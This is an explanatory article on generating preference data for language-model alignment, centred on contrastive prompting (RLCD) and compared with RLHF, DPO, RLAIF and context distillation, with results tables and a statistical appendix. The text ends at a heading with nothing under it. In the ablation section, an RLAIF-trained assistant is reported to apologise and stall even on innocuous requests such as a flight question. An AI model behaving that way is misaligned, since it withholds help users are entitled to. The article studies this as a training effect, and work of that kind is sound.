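# Generating preference data for alignment with positive and negative prompts

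## Preference pairs and why their labels are noisy

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. At that stage, it will continue a request in any way the corpus makes likely, including unhelpful and harmful ways. To steer it, developers usually finish training with preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same request, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training on many thousands of pairs makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. In the original form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers read both responses and mark the better one, which is slow and expensive.

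Contrastive prompting produces such pairs without the workers. A developer sends the model the same request twice, once with an instruction to follow a principle such as harmlessness (the positive prompt) and once with an instruction to violate it (the negative prompt). The developer then marks the answer to the positive prompt as chosen. The neutral prompt is the request alone, as a user would send it. The method combines reinforcement learning from AI feedback with context distillation, two older methods, and is meant to avoid a weakness in each.

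### From a pair to a reward

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into odds of winning. It assumes that every response $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and it gives the probability that a labeller marks $y_1$ as better than $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

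Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a reward one point higher than the other's wins about 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead wins about 95% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities.

Nobody can observe $r$, so developers estimate it with a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below.

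Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price the model could wander into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

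### Direct preference optimization

The separate reward model turns out to be dispensable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and the whole divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving that for the reward gives

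$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But $Z(x)$ depends on the request alone, and both responses in a pair answer the same request, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

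$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first fraction compares the probability of the chosen response under the current model with its probability under the reference model, where training starts. Its logarithm is positive if training has made that response more likely. The second fraction does the same for the rejected response. Subtracting the second term from the first gives a margin, $\sigma$ turns the margin into the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the label, and the negative logarithm makes the loss high when that probability is low. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller move away from the reference is enough to make the loss low. At the first step both fractions equal one, so every pair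 has a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted more heavily when the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

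The weight can also amplify label errors. If a label is wrong and the model already ranks the pair correctly, the disagreement counts as the model's mistake, and the update towards the wrong label is larger than a correct label on the same pair would have caused.

The standard recipe also assumes that the developer samples both responses from the reference model. If that isn't possible, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Responses written under a special instruction depart from this recipe because the model might almost never produce them from the neutral prompt.

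### A language model as the judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this pipeline but replaces the worker with a judge, a language model that decides which of two finished responses is better. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) built an influential version at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to hostile requests, and fine-tuned on the rewrites. Then they sampled two responses from the fine-tuned model to each of 182,831 such requests.

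The judge received each pair as a multiple-choice question, with a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen (for example, an instruction to choose the less harmful response). Bai and colleagues used the probabilities the judge assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as soft labels, so a pair might be labeled 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. They added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm.

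In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) reported that AI feedback performed comparably to human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. They also found gains over a supervised baseline when the AI judge was the same checkpoint from which training started.

AI labels can work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the human comparison probability with a proxy, which leaves open how closely the proxy matches human judgment and how its bias affects downstream results. Matching human judgment is hardest when the two responses are similar. RLAIF produces many such pairs because it samples both responses from the same model with the same prompt, so they differ only by chance.

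*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which proposed contrastive prompting as an alternative, gives an example. A user has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation, and the assistant has already suggested forging a document. Now the user wants to make a vile accusation against the person. Of two responses sampled from Meta's LLaMA-7B, one recommends making the accusation in a tweet and the other recommends replacing it with a vaguer insult. The judge, also LLaMA-7B, gave the tweet 0.422 and the vaguer insult 0.577.

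The vaguer insult is arguably slightly milder, but both responses help with the smear, so a model trained on this pair learns to prefer one way of helping over another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference probabilities for this pair correspond to a reward gap of about 0.31. The pair's margin was at the 60th percentile of the RLAIF data, so more than half of the pairs had even smaller margins.

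Sometimes the responses differ, but the judge rates them almost equally. For the same request, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA produced one reply offering to help and another advising against the accusation unless it was true. The judge gave 0.514 to the offer and 0.485 to the advice.

To measure label accuracy (the share of pairs in which the response marked chosen really is the better one), Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences and compared its verdicts with the judge's:

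| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. The errors probably have more than one cause, and the damage they do depends on the cause. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 7B judge favoured whichever response came second, and it did give the second response the higher probability in all of the first five randomly selected harmlessness pairs they print. If the responses are in random order, this bias has the same effect as labelling at random. Random labels waste data, but they don't teach the reward model anything false, because on average they favour neither response.

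Scores below 0.5 are more worrying because they suggest that the judge is wrong in a consistent direction, which a reward model can learn. One explanation from Yang and colleagues is that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one.

These figures make contrastive prompting look somewhat better than it is. They were measured against an imperfect 7B model, and the judges' prompts contained no worked examples, whereas those of Bai and colleagues did. With such examples and the 30B judge, Yang and colleagues did get a reward model that agreed with humans more often than chance.

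Close pairs still occur with stronger judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judge models on 5,000 prompts, with each judge rating one response at a time from 1 to 10. Chosen responses often scored above 8, rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

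Showing the judge both responses together, as Constitutional AI does, recovered much of the lost signal. On 3,662 tied pairs for which a reference standard gave a preference, the judge reached a decision 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. It did far better than LLaMA-7B, but about one label in five was still wrong. These figures exclude pairs for which the reference standard also gave no preference.

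Other researchers try to repair the labels afterwards. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several methods. One trains a reward model on the dataset, treats the pairs with the smallest gap between chosen and rejected as mislabelled, and deletes or flips them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) changes the DPO loss so that a pair can count partly as a tie, which weakens the update. On a dataset that records disagreement among human annotators, the average weight on "tie" was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators had called ties, a small difference in the right direction. Because these repairs work on existing pairs, they cannot create a difference in quality where sampling produced none.

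### Context distillation

Context distillation uses no judge. It trains a model to behave as if it had been given an instruction that is no longer in its prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant improved their models' behaviour. Including the prompt every time uses context and computing time, so they wanted the models to behave the same way without it.

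Fine-tuning on the prompt itself does something different, and they illustrate this with counting. A model that sees the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the numbers 1 to 63 learns that texts of this sort exist, and has no reason to open its next text with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore trained on the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

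where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ the prompt, $X$ ordinary text and $p_\theta$ the model in training, which does not see $C$. The original version involved no new responses. Askell and colleagues ran existing text, half of it general training data and half Stack Exchange questions with their answers, through the prompted model. They stored the 50 likeliest tokens at each position with their probabilities, then trained the unprompted model to reproduce those. In later versions, including the one that Yang and colleagues use as a baseline, the model answers requests under an improved prompt and developers fine-tune it on the answers with the improvement removed.

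Distillation works reasonably well. Distilled models produced about as little toxic text as prompted ones, and contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted model only about 53% of the time.

Context distillation has no rejected response. The model copies whatever the improved prompt produced, including its faults, and nothing in the data identifies them as faults. In a preference pair, a fault that both responses share largely cancels out, because the update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

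Askell and colleagues give some evidence on how much is lost by training without the bad example in each pair. They trained some models to imitate the good example and others to score it above the bad one, then tested how well each model picked out better examples. Training on both examples did far better on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as ranking summaries, but made little difference on tasks with a right or wrong answer, such as whether code passes its tests. The experiment tested how well models judge examples, not how well they write, so it is only indirect evidence about context distillation. Still, helpfulness and harmlessness look more like the quality of a summary than like whether code passes a test.

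Contrastive prompting generates one response in each pair with a prompt that encourages the desired behaviour and the other with a prompt that discourages it. The prompts determine the label, so no judge is involved.

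## Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation, 2023

Yang and colleagues at Meta AI, UC Berkeley and UCLA developed Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (RLCD), the best-documented version of contrastive prompting. They wanted to align a base model, which has only learned to predict text, without human labels or help from a stronger model. They used LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, which were small compared with the leading models even in 2023, so their results mostly show how the method behaves when a weak model writes the training data.

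### Making the pairs

RLCD starts from conversations that stop just before the assistant's next reply. For the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks, Yang and colleagues took slightly more than 40,000 conversations each from training data that Anthropic had published. The data included human preference labels, but they did not use these in the main experiments. For the third task, writing story outlines, they used 40,000 premises from the internet, most of them 10 to 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

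A base model continues documents and has not been trained to follow instructions, so Yang and colleagues put the instruction inside the document. Each conversation ends with "Assistant:", and they inserted a short tag before the colon. The positive prompt might end with "Assistant (harmless response):" and the negative prompt with "Assistant (harmful response):". The model continues both prompts, and the two continuations form the preference pair.

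The assistant's earlier turns get the opposite tag from the response being generated. If the positive prompt ends with "(helpful, honest, inoffensive response)", every previous assistant turn in it is tagged "(unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response)". The negative prompt reverses these tags. Yang and colleagues say only that this increases the contrast. It probably works because a base model treats the earlier turns as examples of what the tags mean. In many of the harmlessness conversations, the assistant has already given bad advice. That advice is tagged "toxic" in the positive prompt, so the new tag signals that the next reply should be different. In the negative prompt, the same advice is tagged "inoffensive", so a reply tagged "toxic" should be even worse.

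For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote a pair of tags for each of the sixteen principles in Constitutional AI and drew one pair at random for each conversation. For helpfulness, they used a single pair, "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)". For the outlining task, they used three pairs of opening lines instead of tags, aimed at how interesting and well formed the outline was and whether it stuck to the premise.

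The conversation about ruining someone's reputation shows how RLCD differs from RLAIF. Both RLAIF responses helped with the smear. When Yang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the positive prompt, it called the accusation a bad idea, probably false, and possibly serious in its consequences. Given the negative prompt, it urged the user to go ahead and added that "the Internet never forgets". RLCD labels the warning as chosen without having a model compare the two replies.

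That also means RLCD doesn't catch pairs in which the worse response is marked as chosen. When a user asked what other chips would do for nachos, LLaMA-7B answered "What is your purpose?" under the helpful tag and suggested nacho cheese chips under the unhelpful one. RLCD marked the useless question as chosen. Such errors are common with a 7-billion-parameter model, although RLCD's labels were more accurate than RLAIF's in every setting that Yang and colleagues checked.

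Because RLCD doesn't use a judge, it also avoids having to fit the conversation and both responses into one prompt. This reduces the computation and context length required, and the reduction grows with the length of the responses.

### Two rules for writing the prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative prompt to produce responses with the desired attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible.

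The positive and negative tags need similar wording because the reward model is trained only on finished responses and labels, which don't indicate which difference between the responses the developer had in mind. If the positive tag were a courteous paragraph and the negative tag a single rude word, the responses would probably differ in tone and length as well as in harmfulness, and the reward model could reach a low loss by scoring courtesy. Reinforcement learning would then produce a courteous model that might not be harmless.

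The two rules can conflict, since a long, vivid description may make the responses differ more than a plain one would. Yang and colleagues advise developers to give more weight to similar wording, because they found that training amplified even slight hints in the tags. Their tags are much shorter than the judge's instructions. For example, one instruction was to choose the response that sounded most like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say, while the corresponding tags were "(simulating a very kind person)" and "(simulating a really evil person)". They also cut most references to politeness, after noticing that the model otherwise learned to open with stock polite phrases.

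Yang and colleagues apply the wording rule unevenly in their own tags. "(thoughtful response)" and "(thoughtless response)" differ by a suffix, but "(politically correct response)" and "(racist, sexist, socially biased response)" differ in length and don't describe opposite ends of one scale. The outline prompts match even less closely. One pair uses "Here is a possible outline" and "Sure. The story starts with". The positive half is the ordinary opening for the task, so all the contrast comes from the negative half. They accepted the mismatch because every outline prompt ends with "1.", which makes the model start at the same point in the same format.

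The choice of attribute matters as much as the wording. Several of the harmlessness tags also mention helpfulness, as the principles in Constitutional AI do. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the sixteen pairs with four that mentioned only harm, toxicity, ethics and offence. GPT-4 still judged the RLCD model less harmful than the RLAIF model in 80.3% of comparisons, but the RLCD model now often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Such replies can easily be harmless, and no tag discouraged them.

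### Training and evaluation

RLCD then follows the usual steps of training a reward model and running PPO, both starting from LLaMA-7B. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.032 for $\beta$, the penalty on drifting from LLaMA-7B, and training runs of 20 to 80 steps with 512 responses per step. They used only 20 steps for outlines because longer runs degraded the output.

Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation uses the settings with the highest average score from the method's own reward model on 1,000 validation prompts. This keeps human judgment and stronger models out of the tuning, which suits the method's purpose, but it could also favour settings that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Settings for the RLAIF runs were selected the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is fair in this respect.

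The model in training was always LLaMA-7B. The training responses came from LLaMA-7B in one set of runs and from LLaMA-30B in another, so the 30B runs measure how well each method passes on the behaviour of a larger model to a smaller one. There were three opponents:

- LLaMA-7B without further training.
- RLAIF, which Yang and colleagues rebuilt themselves because Anthropic's code and models were not public. The judge was the same model that wrote the responses.
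- Context distillation on the responses to RLCD's positive prompts.

For each comparison, human raters scored 200 pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 to 8, and GPT-4 chose the better output in 1,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD's output, and RLCD's average human score, rescaled so that the two models' scores add up to 9 and a tie is 4.5.

| RLCD against | Source of training responses | Rater | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
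|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 7B | GPT-4 | 82.8% | 90.7% | 76.0% |
| | 7B | Humans | 5.44 | 6.52 | 6.02 |
| | 30B | GPT-4 | 78.9% | 81.3% | 55.7% |
| | 30B | Humans | 5.59 | 6.42 | 5.03 |
| RLAIF | 7B | GPT-4 | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| | 7B | Humans | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
| | 30B | GPT-4 | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| | 30B | Humans | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| Context distillation | 7B | GPT-4 | 69.7% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
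| | 7B | Humans | 4.51 | 5.73 | 5.67 |
| | 30B | GPT-4 | 64.5% | 74.9% | 62.2% |
| | 30B | Humans | 4.80 | 5.72 | 5.78 |

When LLaMA-7B generated the responses, both human raters and GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF by a wide margin on every task. The RLCD model was more harmless but still helpful. On the harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 found it more helpful than the RLAIF model in 71.0% of comparisons, though human raters saw only a small difference (4.64 against 4.36).

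RLCD also clearly beat context distillation on helpfulness and outlines at both model sizes. Both methods used the same positive responses, so the gap reflects the combined effect of the negative responses, the reward model and PPO. On harmlessness, human raters rated the two methods equally when the data came from the 7B model.

When LLaMA-30B generated the responses, most of RLCD's advantage over RLAIF disappeared. Human raters scored RLCD equal or better on every task, but only by tiny margins. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, an average over 200 of them would have a standard error of about 0.14, and all three human scores against RLAIF would be within two standard errors of a tie. GPT-4 preferred RLCD 47.8% of the time on helpfulness, which is too close to 50% to show a clear preference. On outlines, it preferred RLCD 35.9% of the time, which is too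 far below 50% to be explained by chance, so GPT-4 favored the RLAIF outlines.

On outlines, GPT-4 favoured RLAIF and humans slightly favoured RLCD. Yang and colleagues found that in this comparison GPT-4 and humans agreed on 59.0% of the pairs they both rated for outlines, 62.8% for helpfulness and 75.4% for harmlessness. They suggest that both models' outputs were good enough by then to make the choice hard. They also trained a separate reward model on human preferences, which gave the RLCD model the higher average score on harmlessness (1.28 against 0.98) and the RLAIF model the higher one on helpfulness (0.91 against 0.80). The two methods seem to have been about equal with 30B data, with RLCD somewhat ahead on harmlessness.

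Part of the change came from RLAIF, which improved because a larger model labels better. But RLCD itself also gained little from the larger model. The share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD to untrained LLaMA-7B fell from 90.7% to 81.3% on helpfulness and from 76.0% to 55.7% on outlines. Human scores for outlines also fell, from 6.02 to 5.03. The larger model had produced less useful pairs. Yang and colleagues used the same tags for both sizes and suspect that a larger model needs gentler ones.

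### What the ablations isolate

An RLCD pair differs from an RLAIF pair in both of its prompts and in the source of its label. Yang and colleagues tested variants of RLCD that change only some of these. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred standard RLCD to each variant and, for reference, to plain RLAIF.

| Opponent of standard RLCD | Source of training responses | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
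|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLAIF | 7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| RLAIF with the positive prompt | 7B | 81.2% | 89.9% | 81.0% |
| RLAIF with all-or-nothing labels | 7B | 85.3% | 87.5% | 71.3% |
| RLCD pairs relabelled by a judge | 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| Plain RLAIF | 30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| RLCD pairs relabelled by a judge | 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

The better text that RLCD's positive prompt yields does not explain its advantage over RLAIF. Yang and colleagues tested this by sampling both RLAIF responses from the positive prompt and letting the judge choose between them. The resulting model lost to RLCD about as heavily as plain RLAIF did, 81.2% to 18.8% on harmlessness.

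Another possible explanation is the format of the labels. RLCD's labels are binary, whereas the 7B judge's soft labels were often close to 0.5, and a reward model trained on such labels learns only weak preferences. Rounding the judge's labels to 0 or 1 helped a little on outlines and not at all on the other two tasks.

In the most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's contrasting responses, discarded the automatic labels, and had the judge model pick the better response. With the 7B judge, this variant did no better than plain RLAIF. Standard RLCD beat it 86.0% to 14.0% on harmlessness, almost the same margin as against plain RLAIF. LLaMA-7B could write a good and a bad response on request, but could not reliably identify the better one afterwards. At that size, contrastive prompts helped by supplying labels rather than by making the responses easier to judge.

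Relabelling with the 30B judge did little harm to results on harmlessness and helpfulness, and it improved results on outlines, where GPT-4 preferred the relabelled version in 63.6% of comparisons. Plain RLAIF had almost the same win rate against standard RLCD, 64.1%, so on outlines the source of the labels apparently mattered much more than whether the pairs contrasted. Win rates against a common opponent are only an indirect way to compare two models, but the match suggests that the 30B judge's labels captured more about what makes a good outline than the prompts could express. One negative prompt, for example, specified only "a very generic outline", and a model given that prompt might still write a decent one.

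The RLAIF judge in these experiments also lacked the worked examples that Bai and colleagues had given theirs. When Yang and colleagues added them, the 7B judge remained poor, and GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 80.2% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30B judge, GPT-4 instead found the RLAIF model less harmful in 57.9% of comparisons, but it found the RLCD model more helpful in 56.9%.

The sample outputs explain the split. The RLAIF model often apologised, said it wasn't sure how to help, and offered to ask some questions. It did this both when a user wanted tools for breaking into a storage shed and when a user merely mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the worked examples, which dealt only with harm and so outweighed the parts of the instructions that asked for helpfulness. RLCD had a similar problem when its tags mentioned only harm.

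In a last variant, Yang and colleagues tested whether RLCD keeps its advantage when a developer has some human labels. For both methods, humans labelled a fifth of the preference data and the 7B model supplied the rest. RLCD still won 68.9% of comparisons on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, down from about 85% on both. The human labels made up for much of the 7B judge's weakness.

### Reward models that barely agree with people

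Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labelled response pairs and counted how often each gave the higher score to the response the human preferred.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |

RLCD's reward models did better in every case. Still, one of them agreed with humans only 52.4% of the time, barely above chance, yet GPT-4 found the assistant trained with it less harmful than the untrained model in 82.8% of comparisons. The RLAIF reward model with 30B data agreed with humans less often than chance, and the assistant trained with it also avoided harm reasonably well.

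One explanation is that the test requires finer distinctions than the training does. Many human-labelled pairs contain two responses of similar quality. RLCD trains its reward model on pairs that are meant to be far apart, so the model may recognise a flagrantly harmful response but be unable to tell which of two mediocre ones is better. If 5% of the test pairs contained a flagrant difference, and the reward model got all of those right and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be 52.5%. Even that limited ability could be enough for PPO to improve a base model that often goes along with harmful requests. Yang and colleagues did not break the accuracy down this way, so the explanation is untested.

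The human labels may also measure something slightly different. Yang and colleagues point out that their harmlessness tags also prompt for helpfulness, and the two can conflict. A reward model that scores polite, informative replies highly could disagree with a labeller who considered only harm. The labels also contain mistakes, which lower the score that even a perfect reward model could reach.

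Accuracy is also an average over pairs collected separately, while PPO pushes the model towards whichever of its own responses score highest. Those scores can go to good answers even when the reward model is poor on average, or to strange answers when it is fairly accurate. Agreement with human labels is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of the final model, and the evaluation of that model deserves more weight. That evaluation has a weakness too, since GPT-4 supplied most of the judgments and the RLCD models usually wrote longer answers than the RLAIF models.

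The low agreement for RLAIF with 7B data probably reflects a real failure. At 35.6%, it is far below chance, and Yang and colleagues found that the resulting assistant's outputs were also poor. RLCD's 84.8% win rate on harmlessness is therefore partly due to the weakness of the RLAIF assistant.

### Later tests and uses

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested RLCD on larger models or with DPO. There appears to be no published replication of their full experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from papers that propose a rival method and run RLCD as a baseline, but their authors have less reason to tune RLCD carefully than to tune their own method.

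In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of the procedure with a much stronger model, Google's PaLM 2-L, which they used to create pairs for question answering, general instructions and the summarization of Reddit posts. They trained four small reward models on each set of pairs and measured how often these predicted the preferred response in held-out data. Reward models trained on RLCD pairs were more accurate than those trained on RLAIF pairs in all twelve combinations of model and task, by roughly 2 to 11 percentage points. For example, Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy on general instructions was 73.4% with RLCD pairs and 62.9% with RLAIF pairs.

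RLCD's data thus keeps its advantage with at least some capable models, though the 30B results might have suggested otherwise. However, Shen and colleagues did not directly compare assistants trained with RLCD to assistants trained with RLAIF. Their own method did better than RLCD in most cases. It has the model write one response and then improve or damage it in specified ways, such as making a summary less accurate.

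Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable result in *PopAlign*. They had Yi-34B-Chat, which was already trained as an assistant, write responses under positive and negative tags, then used DPO to train the smaller Yi-6B-Chat on the pairs. A GPT model compared each resulting model with one trained by their own method, so a score of 50 means a tie.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
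|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat before training | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| RLAIF | 49.5 | 34.5 |
| Context distillation | 43.4 | 31.9 |
| RLCD | 35.9 | 47.2 |

RLCD made the model much more helpful, but also more harmful than it had been at the start. RLAIF had little effect on either. GPT-4 agreed with 75.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 pairs, so they were far from random. The increase in harmfulness may instead have come from the content of the pairs. Yang and colleagues had trained separate models for harmlessness and helpfulness, each on conversations suited to that goal. Wang and colleagues used a single contrast for both goals, helpful and harmless against unhelpful and harmful, on a general collection of instructions. If most of those requests were innocuous, the two responses would differ mainly in helpfulness, and DPO would train the model to comply more readily. They make the related point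 that popular models and prompts differ mostly in helpfulness because developers have optimised for it.

The experiment doesn't show which change caused the loss, because it used a chat model instead of a base model as the generator, DPO instead of PPO, and different requests. But it does show that naming two attributes in a tag doesn't guarantee that both will improve, and that the results on LLaMA don't necessarily hold for a model that has already learned to refuse.

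Wang and colleagues also used a more elaborate prompt to have the model describe what would make a good (or bad) answer to the request before writing that answer. GPT-4 agreed with 91.5% of the resulting labels. The extra step makes the model spell out what "unhelpful" would mean for each request, which a fixed tag leaves it to work out implicitly.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment...* raises the issue of labels more directly.

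*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) includes RLCD as a baseline, with the original pair of prompts. The paper objects that the response to the positive prompt is not certain to be the better one, because a model may misunderstand the instruction and sampling is random. The nacho pair is an example of this. The paper proposes having the model score the finished responses as well.

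Work on reasoning has found a different weakness in negative prompts. *RLCSD* (2026) describes a method for problems with checkable answers that scores a model's own solution twice, once alongside a correct hint and once alongside a wrong one. The difference between the two scores determines which parts of the solution training reinforces. A single wrong hint was unreliable because it often contained a different kind of error from the one in the solution, and the signal then pointed the wrong way 51% of the time. Averaging over several wrong hints cut this to under 8%. RLCD doesn't use hints or score solutions this way, but a negative tag has a similar limitation because it describes only one of the many ways a model can be bad. Drawing from sixteen pairs of tags, as Yang and colleagues did for harmlessness, gives some protection.

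At least one family of released models was trained on data from something close to contrastive prompting. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and describes several automated ways of producing training data. For mathematics, the developers contrasted correct and incorrect solutions, and for code they ran the programs against tests. For safety and values, which have no such check, they compiled principles to follow and principles to avoid, then instructed language models to write responses that either kept to these guidelines or deviated from them.

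These responses served as "a reference for demonstration and preference data", which could mean that the developers paired them directly or used them more loosely. The developers trained the model with DPO on all the preference data, then added a stage in which a reward model picked the best and worst of several new responses. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* credits the idea to Constitutional AI and does not mention RLCD in describing the technique. It does not report results without these responses, and human annotators ranked other responses for the same training. Qwen2 therefore shows that the developers of a large released model found the technique worth using, but not how much it contributed.

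## How far apart the two prompts must push the outputs

RLCD labels a pair by the prompts that produced it, so its labels are more accurate than chance only if the positive prompt produces better responses. How much better they need to be depends on the alternative labeling method. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a small statistical model to compare the prompts' labels with a judge's. They report only a few values, two of them from simulation, but their assumptions are simple enough to give exact formulas.

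### Separation against the judge's error

Suppose every response has a true quality on a single scale, such as harmlessness. Suppose also that the quality of responses to any one prompt is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean that depends on the prompt. The separation, $\Delta$, is the mean for the positive prompt minus the mean for the negative one. At a separation of 1, the average response to the positive prompt is better than about 84% of responses to the negative prompt.

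The judge's estimate of each response's quality is the true quality plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The judge picks the response with the higher estimate. Yang and colleagues set $s$ to 1 because the same LLaMA model writes and judges the responses. They suspect $s$ is actually higher for small models, since the judge has to read both responses in one long prompt.

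In RLAIF, both responses come from the same prompt. Their true difference $D$ then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and the difference $E$ between the judge's two errors has a variance of $2s^2$. The judge is right when $D$ and $D+E$ have the same sign. To find how often that happens, rescale $D$ and $E$ to equal variance and plot them as the two coordinates of a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The judge is wrong when $E$ has the opposite sign to $D$ and outweighs it, and those cases fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(s)$. Dividing their total angle by the full circle gives the error rate, so

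$$P(\text{judge right}) = 1 - \frac{\arctan(s)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(1/s)}{\pi}$$

With $s = 1$ this is 0.75, the value that Yang and colleagues give.

The accuracy of the prompts' labels is easier to find. The quality of the positive response minus that of the negative one has mean $\Delta$ and variance 2, and the label is right whenever this difference is above zero:

$$P(\text{prompt label right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

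Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 0.50 at a separation of 0, 0.76 at 1, 0.92 at 2 and 0.98 at 3. Setting the two formulas equal gives the separation at which the prompts match a given judge:

| Judge's error $s$ | Judge's accuracy | Separation needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 2.01 |

The prompts can label pairs more accurately than a mediocre judge without pushing the outputs far apart. At a separation of 0.95, the two sets of responses still overlap heavily, and the prompts label the worse response as preferred in a quarter of pairs.

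### Pairs that are close together

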